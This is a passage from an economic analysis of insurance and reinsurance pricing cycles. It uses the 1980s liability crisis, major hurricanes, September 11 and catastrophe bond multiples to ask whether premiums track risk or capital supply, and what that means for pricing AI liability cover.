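Cummins and Danzon also find slightly higher prices when the whole industry has more capital, which is harder to reconcile with the capacity-constraint model. A 10% increase in industry capital relative to its recent average is associated with a price about 0.6% higher, whereas the model predicts a lower price. But the industry figure is the same for all 45 insurers in any year, so this estimate is effectively based on nine observations. Those nine years also include a severe and unusual crisis.

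### The liability crisis of the 1980s

The US liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s is the closest of these episodes to what AI insurers might face. Claims could arrive years after insurers sold the policies, and insurers did not know how far courts would extend liability. According to Cummins and Weiss, liability premiums rose by 78% in 1985 and 68% in 1986, roughly tripling in two years. Some buyers paid several hundred percent more, and many could not get cover at any price. The Brookings Institution's *The Distribution of the Insurance Market Effects of Tort Liability Reforms* reports that many observers blamed the price increases for wider economic damage, such as motels removing diving boards from their pools.

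In *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, Abraham lists the simple explanations offered at the time, including falling interest rates, price gouging by insurers and an explosion in liability. Economists mainly debated how much of the crisis to attribute to scarce capital and how much to claims.

Scott Harrington argued in 1988 that higher and less certain claims caused much of the increase. The figures Cummins and Danzon assembled support this. Reported losses on general liability more than tripled between 1983 and 1987. Most of the acceleration came from money insurers set aside for future claims. These reserves could have been an excuse to raise prices, but actual payments had caught up by 1987–88. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* likewise traces both the shortage of cover in the early 1980s and the later price increases to rising liability costs.

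Falling interest rates added to the increase. An insurer that expects to pay $100 in five years needs $57 today if it can earn 12% a year, but $71 if it can earn 7%. A fall of that size would raise the premium by about a quarter even if the risk and the insurer's capital stayed the same.

Prices had also started from a low level. Harrington and Danzon describe in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* how premium rates fell and insurers' results worsened in the soft market before the crisis. Cummins and Danzon calculate that by 1985–86 the ratio of premiums to discounted claims had recovered to only slightly above its level in more normal years. They conclude that capacity constraints did not play a significant role.

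Winter gives capital a larger role, arguing that losses depleted it in 1984 and that insurers then restricted supply, as the capacity-constraint model predicts. But Winter's own regressions support the model only for the decades before 1980. In the 1980s, prices were lower when insurers had less capital, the opposite of what the model predicts. Winter responds that the data omit reinsurers' capital. If reinsurers were short of capital, insurers could have faced a shortage that did not appear in their own accounts. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu regard this explanation as an open question.

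Higher expected claims probably explain more of the increase than scarce capital does, but the recovery of prices from their low point still matters when premiums are used to estimate risk. Suppose premiums tripled while insurers went from charging 80% of discounted claims to charging 110%. That change alone would raise premiums by 38%, and discounted claims would have to rise by about 118% to account for the rest. An outsider who attributed the whole increase to risk would overestimate the growth in claims, putting it at 200%, even though the final price was close to normal. Winter's model can also explain part of the recovery, because it treats low prices in a soft market as a result of spare capital.

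### Why the accounts can't separate claims from capital

Bad news about claims often changes both insurers' capital and the claims they expect in future. When asbestos claims came in on old policies, insurers had to set aside more money, which reduced their capital, and they learned that similar policies might cost more in future. Adjustments for old policies grew from about 12% of reported general liability losses in 1980–83 to 24% in 1985, according to Cummins and Danzon. A regression on yearly totals would show premiums rising as capital fell, which could be explained by either the loss of capital or the higher expected claims.

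Uncertainty makes the separation harder still. In the earlier example, $30 of capital per policy kept the premium at $10 when a bad year cost $40. If insurers come to fear that a bad year could cost $50, while the average cost they expect stays the same, the premium rises to $20. It would have stayed at $10 if they had held $40 of capital per policy. The increase requires both greater uncertainty and limited capital, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

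Accounts also omit the loss underwriters expected when they set the price. The claims insurers later report in them can differ greatly from that expectation. If insurers expected many claims that never came, their margins would look high in hindsight even if they had charged only for the risk as they saw it.

Premium totals also don't show how the cover changed. In a survey of large US companies that Cummins and Danzon cite, the median price of basic general liability cover rose 54% between 1985 and 1986, and the median price of excess cover, which pays only the part of a loss above the basic policy's limit, rose 214%. Scarce capital could explain the difference, because insuring rare, large losses takes more capital per dollar of expected claims, but rising claims could explain it too. If a typical claim grows from $1.2 million to $1.5 million, an insurer covering the first $1 million still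 pays $1 million, but one covering the excess pays $500,000 instead of $200,000.

Insurers may also change which customers they cover. Lei and Browne find that malpractice insurers with weaker capital chose their business more cautiously, for example by concentrating on fewer products. A later fall in their loss ratio could come partly from safer policies, not only from higher prices for the same risk.

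More years of accounts would help only slowly, because severe hard markets are rare and each has its own mix of claims, interest rates and legal changes. Comparing contracts that the same disaster affected differently is more likely to separate the effect of capital supply on premiums from the effect of risk.

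## Prices after hurricanes and the September 11 attacks

A hurricane costs reinsurers money, and it can also convince them that hurricanes are worse than they had thought. Either effect raises the price of hurricane cover in Florida, so a rise in that price doesn't show how much each contributed. The price of earthquake cover in California is more useful for separating them, because a hurricane reveals very little about earthquakes but the same reinsurers often cover both.

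Suppose a reinsurer sells one contract in each state, each with an expected loss of $2 million and a premium of $4 million. After a hurricane, the Florida premium rises to $6 million. If everyone has learned that hurricanes will cost 50% more than they had assumed, the California premium should stay at $4 million. If the reinsurer has lost capital and raised its multiple of expected loss from 2 to 3, the California premium should rise to $6 million too. Economists call the first kind of change, in which people revise their estimate of the risk, probability updating.

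### Reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994

Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, applied this test to 489 contracts that Guy Carpenter brokered for 37 US insurers between 1970 and 1994. Catastrophe losses in 1992–94, the last three years of the sample, came to $38.6 billion in 1994 dollars, more than in the previous 43 years combined.

Froot and O'Connell defined a contract's price as its multiple, which is the premium divided by the expected loss. They took the premium from the broker's records but had to estimate the expected loss. They used records of US catastrophes since 1949, adjusted for inflation and for the growth of property in risky places, to estimate how often each type of disaster struck each region and how much it tended to cost. They then simulated 1,250 years of disasters and calculated what each contract would have paid in each year.

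For example, an insurer with 10% of the market in the Southeast might have a contract that covers $100 million of losses above the first $200 million. A simulated hurricane that costs all insurers there $2.5 billion would cost this one $250 million, and the reinsurer would pay $50 million. A $4 billion hurricane would cost it $400 million, and the reinsurer would pay the full $100 million. The average payment over all the simulated years is the contract's expected loss. Froot and O'Connell use this expected loss to measure the quantity of reinsurance, because a contract with a high limit provides little protection if it hardly ever pays.

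Their regressions explain how a contract's price changes from one year to the next:

change in price = a + b × disaster losses + c × disaster losses × exposure + a random error.

The coefficient b is the effect on every contract, including those the disaster could never have triggered. A shortage of capital should make b positive. The coefficient c is the additional effect on contracts exposed to that kind of disaster, and probability updating should make it positive. Losses in the quarter just before a contract began had no effect on its price, probably because reinsurers take time to find out what they owe. The regressions therefore use losses from earlier quarters.

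Froot and O'Connell first measured exposure by the insurer's market share in the affected region. On this measure, a $10 billion loss raised the price of all contracts by about 19% on average the following year. An insurer with the region's entire market paid only about 4% more than one with no business there. The general price increase is about four times its standard error, while the difference due to exposure is only 1.4 times its standard error.

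A Florida hurricane may also change people's estimates of hurricane risk in New York, so Froot and O'Connell repeated the test by type of disaster instead of region. The effect on all contracts grew to just over 40%, and the more exposed contracts showed no additional increase. The regressions use logarithms, so the 40% figure is closer to 50% as an ordinary percentage. Insurers also bought about 5% less reinsurance in the regional test and 8% to 16% less in the test by disaster type. If prices had risen only because insurers wanted more protection after a disaster, they would have bought more.

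We can't tell from the study whether AI liability cover would respond in the same way. If it did, an increase of 19% to 40% would add about $0.8 million to $1.6 million to the price of the $4 million AI policy in the earlier example.

The larger estimate is less robust than the smaller one. When Froot and O'Connell let the exposure effect differ between types of disaster, the common effect of a $10 billion loss dropped from about 41% to 15% and was no longer statistically significant. Prices of contracts more exposed to windstorms rose significantly more after windstorm losses, as probability updating predicts. The regional estimate fell only from 19% to 18% when they let the exposure effect differ between regions.

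Fourteen of the insurers in Froot and O'Connell's study had no business in the Southeast when Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992, yet the price of their reinsurance rose sharply over the next year. Prices also rose more for the five insurers least exposed to hurricanes than for the five most exposed. In a comment published with the study, the economist Jeremy Stein called this perhaps its most compelling evidence.

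Stein's main reservation is that the exposure figures treat two insurers with the same share of the Californian market as equally exposed to earthquakes, even if one of them mostly insures houses near a fault. Errors of this kind tend to push c towards zero and b upwards, so the regressions would attribute to capital some of the effect of probability updating. Stein doubts that the errors could explain the whole result, and suggests checking it with insurers that have no business in California, whose earthquake exposure is certainly zero.

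### When everyone revises every risk

A more serious problem is that Froot and O'Connell use one estimate of the risk for the whole period. Suppose an insurer pays $4 million to pass on $2 million of expected losses. After a hurricane, everyone decides that such losses are twice as likely as they had believed. The insurer agrees to bear more of each loss itself, so it still pays $4 million to pass on $2 million of expected losses by the new estimate. By the old estimate, the contract now covers only $1 million. The study would record that the price doubled and the quantity halved, although the insurer is paying the same amount for the same protection and no reinsurer has lost any capital.

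The comparison with unexposed contracts solves this problem only if a hurricane changes opinions about hurricanes alone. But Cummins and Lewis (2002), in *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting*, see considerable evidence that after Andrew the industry raised its estimates of how large natural disasters of every kind could be. If so, earthquake cover became more expensive partly because insurers expected larger earthquake losses, and b would include that part of the increase. The error in measuring exposure biases the estimate in the same direction, so 19% is more likely to overstate the effect of lost capital than to understate it.

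Because the risk estimate is fixed, the study also compares the premium of a 1975 contract with an estimate that includes Andrew, which nobody in 1975 could have known about. This hindsight may be one reason why some reinsurance in the 1970s and early 1980s appears to have cost less than its expected loss.

How long prices stay high after a disaster also helps distinguish the explanations. If a shortage of capital raised prices, they should fall as reinsurers earn or raise more money. If people have learned something lasting about the risk, at least part of the increase should remain.

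### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $17.9 billion in 1996 prices, according to *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999). By 1993, reinsurance cost between five and seven times its historical average per dollar of expected loss. Prices had been rising since the mid-1980s, a period that included several windstorms and Hurricane Hugo, so Andrew doesn't account for the whole increase. But cover did become scarce after Andrew. Reinsurers withdrew from the catastrophe market and left insurers worried that another disaster might ruin them, according to the Cato Institute, a US think tank.

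Some insurers also learned from Andrew that the way builders had constructed houses in Homestead, Florida, made them less resistant to wind than expected. That is new information about every similar house on the coast, and it justifies a higher premium even if the number of hurricanes stays the same. Cummins and Lewis add that insurers had enough information before Andrew to price hurricane cover more accurately, but either misjudged it or faced regulators who held their rates down. On this view, part of the price increase corrected earlier underpricing.

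Even with better estimates of the risk, a large part of the price remains unexplained. In 1997 USAA, an insurer for US military officers and their families, bought hurricane cover through a catastrophe bond. The modelling firm AIR, which had had five years to take account of Hurricane Andrew, put the expected loss at 0.63% of the limit. Investors received 5.76%, or 9.1 times as much. A few months earlier, the state-run California Earthquake Authority had agreed to buy reinsurance from a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary at 6.3 times its expected loss. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million relative to the market on the first trading day after the announcement, so its shareholders evidently thought the price was generous.

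These multiples do not directly measure a capital shortage. Both contracts covered rare losses, which have high multiples in any market, and Froot suspects that reinsurers also had the market power to charge more. But the denominators already included what modellers had learned from Andrew. Updated probabilities could explain such prices only if investors and reinsurers thought the models were still far too optimistic.

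Model revisions could also lower the estimated risk. Between 1997 and 1999, the payment to investors in USAA's bonds fell by 36%, from 5.76% to 3.66%. The modelled expected loss fell by 30%, from 0.63% to 0.44%, so the payment as a multiple of expected loss fell only from 9.1 to 8.3. USAA's exposure had, if anything, grown slightly, and Froot attributes the lower expected loss to changes in AIR's model. Most of the fall in the premium therefore followed a change in the estimated risk, and no disaster or quiet year is needed to explain it.

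Reinsurance prices began to fall in 1994, about two years after Hurricane Andrew. High premiums had helped reinsurers rebuild their capital, and investors had set up several new reinsurers in Bermuda. Stein points out that Bermuda offered tax advantages to companies that kept billions of dollars in reserve for a disaster.

A simple capital explanation doesn't easily account for the fall in prices, because the Northridge earthquake, then the second most expensive catastrophe insurers had ever faced, struck Los Angeles in January 1994. Cummins and Lewis find that insurers' share prices became persistently more volatile after Andrew but not after Northridge, which suggests that investors learned much less from the earthquake. A supporter of probability updating could conclude that prices rise after a costly disaster only if people learn something from it. Alternatively, reinsurers may have had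 enough capital by 1994 to absorb the loss. Northridge doesn't distinguish between these explanations without a measure of reinsurers' spare capital at the time.

### September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $40 billion, according to *September 11, 2001*, written in August 2002 by Hartwig, the Insurance Information Institute's chief economist. That was about 13% of the $298 billion of capital that US property and liability insurers held in the middle of 2001, which was down from $317 billion six months before. Foreign reinsurers and life insurers paid part of the claims, so the attacks removed less than 13% of that capital. But they came when capital was already shrinking and commercial insurance prices were rising.

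The case for probability updating is strongest for the September 11 attacks. Earlier terrorist attacks had cost insurers $510 million at the World Trade Center in 1993 and $125 million at a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Insurers treated both as exceptions and continued to cover terrorism in ordinary US property policies for little or no extra premium. According to Cummins and Lewis, insurers had assumed that the chance of a terrorist attack on a private company in the US was effectively zero.

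Even a small probability of a very large loss can add a lot to an insurer's expected loss. An insurer might expect to pay an average of $500,000 a year for fires and other ordinary damage to an office tower. If it decides there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that costs $500 million, the expected loss doubles to $1 million a year. The premium could double too, even with no shortage of capital.

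The attacks also showed insurers that one event could produce large claims in property, aviation, life insurance and workers' compensation at once, so they could no longer treat those lines as largely separate. An insurer needs more capital when several lines can have large losses together. As with the liability crisis of the 1980s, nobody can therefore neatly divide the price increase between capital and risk.

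Much of the insurance industry's response to the September 11 attacks was a change in what policies covered, which prices don't show. Almost every reinsurer excluded terrorism at the next renewal, and primary insurers followed where regulators allowed it. By August 2002, 45 states had approved the exclusions. The other five, which included New York and California, accounted for about 36% of US commercial premiums, and no state allowed exclusions in workers' compensation. An index of property premiums from that time would therefore compare 2001 policies that covered terrorism with 2002 policies that often didn't. It would understate how much more expensive the same cover had become. Berkshire Hathaway was one of the few companies still selling terrorism cover, with tight limits and at a high price.

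New capital arrived quickly after the September 11 attacks. Insurance Observer, a trade newsletter, reported in November 2001 that investors had already provided or promised about $15 billion of equity and debt, more than a third of the eventual cost of the attacks. By comparison, insurers in Gron and Lucas's data issued less than $6 billion of shares in two years during the recovery from the 1980s crisis. Yuan's *Property-Liability Insurers Recapitalization* finds that larger insurers and those with better growth prospects were more likely to raise capital after the attacks, while financially weak ones appear to have had difficulty.

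Economists studying the September 11 attacks had no set of matching contracts like the one Froot and O'Connell used, so most of the research compares insurers' share prices. If investors had only revised their estimate of terrorism risk, an insurer's shares should have fallen according to its exposure to terrorism. If capital is scarce and costly to replace, the change in share price should also depend on the insurer's finances, because a financially strong insurer can sell more cover at the new, higher prices, while a weak one has to hold back or raise money on poor terms.

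Cummins and Lewis followed 43 listed US insurers. The insurers' shares fell by about 4% on the first day and 5% over the first week, relative to what overall stock market movements would predict, with no significant difference between strong and weak insurers. Over the next 25 days, the shares of insurers with the two highest ratings from A.M. Best, a rating agency, recovered strongly. Shares of insurers with the next two ratings kept falling, although A.M. Best still classed them as "excellent".

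Major and Froot (2004), in *CAT 48 (9/11) Event Study Data Analysis*, used estimates of what the attacks cost each of 39 insurers to study how much market value an insurer lost per dollar of claims. They measured financial strength with A.M. Best's capital score, on which 100 is the average of an insurer's peers. For insurers that mainly sold commercial cover or reinsurance, their preferred model implies that each dollar of claims reduced market value by about $2.60 at a score of 100 and $1.60 at a score of 150. These exact figures deserve little weight because Major and Froot tried more than a hundred models on each version of the data. The link between greater financial strength and smaller losses per dollar of claims was more robust and appeared in all eight versions.

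In *Insuring September 11th*, Doherty, Lamm-Tennant and Starks (2003) tested predictions from the capacity-constraint model and two related models. They too found that insurers' share prices after the attacks were related to their net losses and to how much they owed relative to their capital, as the models predict.

Together these studies make it hard to believe that probability updating was the only explanation, but they are weaker evidence about premiums. Investors may have expected strong insurers to profit from higher prices across the market, as in the capacity-constraint model. Or they may have expected worried clients to leave weak insurers for strong ones, which might even have forced weak insurers to cut prices. Cummins and Lewis find no link between ratings and share prices after Andrew or Northridge. They suggest that homeowners, who bought much of the cover affected, pay less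 attention to an insurer's finances than companies do. AI developers would presumably behave more like companies.

Private insurers priced terrorism risk without government help for only a short time, because the federal government began backing the market in late 2002 under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. This changed what insurers needed to charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) studies the Act's effects.

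A first large AI loss could resemble September 11 more than a hurricane. Insurers may be covering some AI risks without charging for them, under policies that don't mention AI. If so, an expensive incident would reduce their capital, change their estimate of the risk and lead them to exclude it within a few months. The premiums of developers that could still find cover would be very hard to interpret.

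### Katrina and Ian

Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, is still the most expensive insured catastrophe on record. The reinsurer Swiss Re puts the insured loss at about $105 billion in 2024 prices (Araullo, 2026, *Reinsurance market would need historic losses to budge, Gallagher Re says*). US insurers' net losses reached 59.9% of their capital in 2005, compared with 56.2% in 1997, according to *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses* (2025). The difference is surprisingly small, perhaps because net figures leave out claims that US insurers passed on to reinsurers abroad.

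Reinsurance prices for hurricane-prone areas rose steeply in 2006, but modelling firms also raised their estimates of hurricane losses after Katrina. If a new model raises a contract's expected loss from $2 million to $2.8 million while the premium rises from $4 million to $8 million, the multiple (premium divided by expected loss) rises from 2 to about 2.9. An outsider still using the old model would calculate a multiple of 4 and attribute the whole increase to capital supply.

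But a revised model may still be wrong. Modellers who have just underestimated a disaster have more reason to look for risks they missed than for risks they overestimated. Later revisions can lower the estimates, as happened with USAA's bonds. Investors again funded new reinsurers after Katrina, and prices were falling within about two years, roughly as long as the recovery took after Andrew.

Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in September 2022, is a better natural experiment than its size alone would suggest because most of the capital reinsurers lost that year, according to Bible, was lost on investments. Those losses contain no information about hurricanes. If reinsurers had raised prices only because they updated their estimates of risk, the steep prices of January 2023 would have to be due entirely to what they had learned about the weather.

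They had learned something, but published estimates changed only modestly. S&P Global Ratings estimates that the industry budgeted for about $75 billion of catastrophe losses in 2022 and $85 billion in 2023, an increase of 13%. AIR's model gives higher figures but a smaller increase, from $123 billion to $133 billion, or 8%. Part of that growth comes only from more buildings and higher repair costs. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re attributes 80% to 90% of the yearly growth in catastrophe losses this century to such causes, according to Araullo. An insurer with more property to protect pays a larger premium, but that doesn't give reinsurers a reason to charge more per dollar of expected loss.

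In the following years, estimated losses and prices moved in opposite directions. S&P Global Ratings' estimate of expected losses rose from about $85 billion in 2023 to between $105 billion and $140 billion in 2026. Catastrophe reinsurance prices peaked in 2023 and fell by 15% to 25% at the January and April 2026 renewals alone. Plentiful capital can explain that fall more easily than lower perceived risk can.

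### How large a loss it takes to move the market

Artemis' *At least $115bn to $125bn of cat losses needed to shift property* (2026) reports an April 2026 estimate by the broker Gallagher Re. It would take an insured loss of at least $115 billion to $125 billion, from one event or several, to meaningfully affect the course of property prices.

Gallagher Re's threshold counts only losses above those expected in an average year. If that average is $105 billion to $140 billion, as S&P Global Ratings estimates, insurers would have to lose a total of about $220 billion to $265 billion in a year to reach the threshold. A repeat of Katrina in an otherwise average year would not be quite enough. Araullo names 2017 as the only time that several disasters together have come close. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria raised global insured losses that year to 111% above trend. The same percentage in 2026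 would mean an excess of roughly $117 billion to $155 billion.

Gallagher Re's figure is a judgement about the market, not a statistical estimate like Froot and O'Connell's. As a broker, Gallagher Re also negotiates for buyers of reinsurance, who benefit if reinsurers believe that prices will keep falling. A smaller loss could still slow the fall in prices, or raise them for the type of cover it affected. The threshold will also change. Gallagher Re noted that the low losses of early 2026 would leave reinsurers even better able to withstand later ones, whereas several expensive quarters in a row would use up some of the spare capital.

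A loss of $115 billion in 2026 is worth around $50 billion in 1994 dollars. If each $10 billion still raised prices by 19%, as in the earlier period, a loss of that size would roughly double them. Gallagher Re expects such a loss only to begin to change the direction of prices, as the capacity-constraint model would predict for a market with so much spare capital. After a $100 billion hurricane, an AI developer renewing its policy might have paid a much higher premium in early 2023, when reinsurers were short of capital, but in 2026 it might pay almost the same premium as before the hurricane.

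## Catastrophe bonds and the inflow of investors' money

Reinsurers rarely publish the expected losses behind the contracts they sold in 2023 or 2026, but the seller of a catastrophe bond usually hires a modelling firm to estimate the bond's expected loss and shows the estimate to investors before they buy. An outsider can then calculate the multiple at the time of sale, without waiting for claims. Catastrophe bonds therefore provide the clearest available measure of how much the price of cover changes when the estimated risk does not.

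### How a catastrophe bond works

The market began in the late 1990s, largely because reinsurance had become scarce and expensive after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk* (Tomunen, 2019) describes the usual arrangement. The sponsor, an insurer or government agency that wants protection, sets up the separate company that holds the investors' money and buys reinsurance from it. Investors receive the sponsor's premiums plus the interest on their money. After about three years, they get back whatever the company has not paid to the sponsor.

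One deal often includes several classes of bond, called tranches. Suppose a sponsor sells three tranches of $100 million each. The first covers the sponsor's losses between $200 million and $300 million, the second those between $300 million and $400 million, and the third those between $400 million and $500 million. A hurricane that costs the sponsor $350 million wipes out the first tranche, takes half of the second and leaves the third untouched.

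The modelling firm simulates disasters much as Froot and O'Connell did, but it calculates the damage to each building from its location and construction. Investors see the yearly chance that the bond loses any money, the yearly chance that it loses everything, and the expected loss. For the 675 bonds in Tomunen's data, which run to 2018, these averaged 3.2%, 1.8% and 2.3% respectively. The average spread was 7.3%, more than three times the expected loss.

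Fewer factors besides the insured risk affect the spread than affect an ordinary premium. The money for claims is already in the account, so fear that the insurer will fail doesn't lower the spread, whereas it may lower premiums in Cummins and Danzon's model. Interest rates also affect the spread less than they affect liability premiums, because investors receive the interest on top of the spread.

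### Why expected loss has to be held constant

Multiples differ widely between bonds sold in the same quarter. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) covers 80 tranches from the second quarter of 2026 (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, the wider class of investments that includes these bonds). The riskiest tranche, from Hestia Re, had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, a multiple of about 2. The least risky, from Buttonwood Re, had an expected loss of 0.13%. The lowest spread that quarter was 1.95%, so Buttonwood Re's multiple must have been at least 15.

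The average multiple can therefore fall simply because sponsors bring riskier bonds to market. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it fell by 27%, from 3.14 to 2.29, while the average spread fell by only 8%, from 7.23% to 6.63%. The multiple fell further mostly because the expected loss rose from about 2.3% to 2.9%. If investors had still demanded 4.93 percentage points above expected loss, as they did in 2025, the average multiple would have fallen to about 2.7. On that assumption, the shift to riskier bonds explains half of the decline. The other half is a real fall in price, and Artemis finds lower multiples than a year earlier for both low-risk and high-risk bonds.

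Lane Financial, the consultancy whose calculation appeared in the first section, deals with this problem by comparing multiples at fixed levels of expected loss.

### Highs and lows since 2002

On that basis, Lane and Beckwith (2025), in *ILS Total Returns 2026?*, date two earlier soft markets to 2002–2005 and 2013–2017. Hard markets have been shorter, lasting two to three years. By the end of 2025, multiples were at or below the bottom of their range over the previous 25 years. At the year-end multiple of 2.13, investors receive only 2.89 percentage points a year above the expected loss.

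Estimates in Tomunen (2024), a later version of the same study, fit these dates fairly well. They imply that the margin (the spread minus expected loss) on bonds covering a single type of disaster was about 2.0 percentage points in June 2005 and 5.5 a year later, after Katrina. It reached 7.0 in June 2009, after the disasters and financial crisis of 2008, and was 5.7 in June 2012, after the Tohoku earthquake in Japan. By June 2018 it had fallen to 1.1. Each figure is based on only 22 to 50 bonds, so small differences between years mean little.

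Artemis' averages for new bonds show the latest swing. The last column applies them to the $100 million AI policy from the first section.

| Second quarter | Average multiple | Premium for an expected loss of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.23 | $4.5 million |
| 2023 | 4.82 | $9.6 million |
| 2025 | 3.14 | $6.3 million |
| 2026 | 2.29 | $4.6 million |

An outsider who assumed a constant multiple would conclude that the risk more than doubled between 2021 and 2023 and then halved. These averages do not hold expected loss constant, so part of the swing may come from changes in the kinds of bonds on sale. But the table may well understate the swing for cover against rare, very large losses. Artemis compares the first half of each year from 2023 to 2026 and finds that multiples stayed fairly steady for riskier bonds but fell for bonds covering remote risks.

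Prices also move within a year. Lane (2026), in *Good News, Bad News and Old News*, reports that the yield on outstanding bonds, the equivalent of the spread for bonds already trading, rose from 5.14% to 5.98% in the first quarter of 2026. Their expected loss barely changed, from 2.39% to 2.45%, so the multiple rose from about 2.15 to 2.44. Some of these movements are seasonal, because a hurricane bond becomes less risky as the hurricane season passes. Comparisons between the same months of different years are more reliable, so Tomunen uses June prices wherever possible.

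According to data from the fund manager Plenum Investments in Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (2026), the spread on outstanding catastrophe bonds fell from 6.07% in August 2025 to 5.05% a year later, while their expected loss rose from 2.24% to 2.50%. The multiple, which is the ratio of spread to expected loss, therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.0.

Artemis nevertheless calls returns historically attractive, because investors were earning 6.37% after expected losses, against an average of 3.70% in 2020 and 2021. But 3.81 points of the 6.37% are interest on the collateral, and interest rates were close to zero for most of 2020 and 2021. Without the interest, investors in August 2026 received about 2.55 points for bearing disaster risk. Sponsors pay this part of the return, which was lower than in 2020–21.

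### From the 2023 peak to the January 2027 renewals

Prices fell after 2023 as capital accumulated. AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) puts the whole ILS market at $107 billion at the end of 2024 and $120 billion a year later. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) reports the broker Gallagher Re's broader measure of alternative capital. It was almost $147 billion in mid-2026, 9% more than six months earlier.

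Outside investors supplied only part of the new capital behind the soft market. Traditional reinsurers' capital grew by 4% in the same six months, but from a much larger base. Gallagher Re's figures imply that total capital rose by about $33 billion, to $688 billion, and that alternative capital supplied about $12 billion of the increase. Reinsurers had also earned a return on equity of 19.9%, so their own profits could have paid for much of the rest. Over a longer period, alternative capital has grown roughly in line with the industry. It was about $98 billion in 2018, or 16% of global reinsurance capital, and Aon's figures give the same share for 2024.

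Outside money still affects bond prices. A sponsor first suggests a range for a bond's spread, then adjusts it according to demand. In the second quarter of 2026, the final spread was below the middle of the initial range for 60 of the 70 tranches with full pricing data. Across all 70, it averaged 10% below the middle, compared with 5% a year earlier. Sponsors also sold an average of 32% more of each tranche than they had first planned. Estimates of hurricane risk do not usually change much during the few weeks of a sale, so these reductions mostly reflect investors competing for bonds, although sponsors may have set the initial ranges high.

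Reinsurance prices followed a similar course. The broker Guy Carpenter's index of global property catastrophe prices fell by 16% over the 2026 renewals, according to *Cedents Find Competitive Market Conditions at Midyear Reinsurance Renewals* (Howard, 2026). *Global and US property cat rates down 16%, APAC 19%* (Willard, 2026) reports a 19% decline in Asia and the Pacific. The index is adjusted for changes in expected loss, so the 16% fall is almost entirely a change in the multiple.

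Few in the industry expected prices to stop falling there. In July, Gallagher Re described the market as mid-cycle. Beinsure's *J.P. Morgan forecasts 20% drop in property cat reinsurance rates* reports that the bank expects prices to fall 10% to 20% in January 2027. In November, Green's (2026) *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1* put the likely cuts at 10% or more. If J.P. Morgan is right, prices will have fallen 24% to 33% over two rounds of renewals. The same fall would reduce the $4 million AI premium to about $3 million or slightly less, with no improvement in AI safety.

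Terms may soon loosen as well. In *Reinsurance Market to Experience Further Softening, M&A on Ample Capacity*, a report for the rating agency Fitch, Schneider (2026) notes that reinsurers mostly kept the size of loss at which cover begins unchanged in 2026. Fitch expects competition to shift from prices towards terms in 2027. A price index could then level off while buyers continue to get more cover for their money.

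### Specialist funds and the price of risk

A large margin above expected loss is surprising, because a Florida hurricane has little effect on the value of a pension fund's shares and other bonds. The fund could hold a small amount of hurricane risk without making its total wealth much less certain, so it should accept a spread close to the expected loss.

Tomunen attributes the margin to the small group of people through whom the money has to pass. Most investors lack the expertise to judge these bonds and therefore use specialist funds. They also want the managers to put some of their own wealth into the fund, so that they have a reason to be careful. Managers have limited wealth, which limits how much outside money they can raise, and much of what they own depends on hurricanes and earthquakes. They demand a high return for adding more of the same risk. In simplified form, the model gives

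margin above expected loss = managers' aversion to risk × variance of losses × (size of the market ÷ money in the funds).

Suppose bonds pay 4 points above expected loss and a disaster destroys a fifth of the funds' money, while the amount of risk to cover stays the same. The ratio of risk to money rises by a quarter, which raises the margin to 5 points. If the expected loss is 2% before and after the disaster, the spread rises from 6% to 7%, and the ratio of spread to expected loss, called the multiple, rises from 3 to 3.5.

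The model also predicts that a bond will pay more if it would lose money at the same time as the rest of a fund's portfolio. Tomunen simulated 500,000 years of disasters to measure this exposure, on a scale where the whole market is 1. A 2017 bond for California earthquakes had an expected loss of 1.11% and an exposure of 1.28. A bond for Turkish earthquakes was riskier on its own, with an expected loss of 1.47%, but its exposure was only 0.08 because few other bonds covered Turkey. If the market as a whole paid 4 percentage points above expected loss, the model would predict a multiple of 5.6 for the Californian bond and 1.2 for the Turkish one.

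This single measure explains 71% of the variation in expected returns between 2003 and 2018. Part of that fit is automatic, because the calculation takes the market's average return in each year as given. The measure still explains 63% of the variation among bonds for the same type of disaster in the same year. But actual prices vary less between bonds than the model predicts. Even bonds with almost no exposure paid on average about 1.2 points above expected loss, and the extra return for exposure was about a third smaller than predicted.

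Tomunen's result means the right multiple for a new risk depends on what else its investors hold. Funds that hold mostly Florida hurricane risk might accept a modest return on a first, small AI bond, but demand a much higher one once they held many bonds exposed to the same AI failure.

Some explanations of the high margins do not require scarce capital. Dieckmann (2011) models catastrophes as rare shocks that push investors closer to the minimum they need to live on. A hurricane could then make investors charge more for earthquake risk too, so such spillovers would be weaker evidence of a capital shortage. But the model requires shocks to the economy of 1% to 3%. Tomunen found no significant fall in consumption, output, house prices or share prices after disasters in 13 developed countries between 1950 and 2016, although only 17 of the disasters were large. *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?* suggests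 psychological reasons why investors avoid the bonds even at spreads well above those on comparable risky debt. These might explain a margin that is always high, but it is harder to see why they would vary with the market.

Tomunen also considers whether sponsors know more about their own risks than investors do, or become careless once they have protection. These problems should be much smaller for bonds that pay on a physical measurement such as wind speed. The reward per unit of exposure on those bonds was 1.94 points, compared with 2.06 for all bonds. For earthquake bonds, which climate change should not affect, it was 1.98.

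### Does outside money calm the cycle?

Catastrophe bonds should speed recovery from a disaster. Each bond has its own account and a published estimate of its risk, so investors in a new bond needn't worry about old policyholders' claims or hidden losses, as they might with an ordinary insurer.

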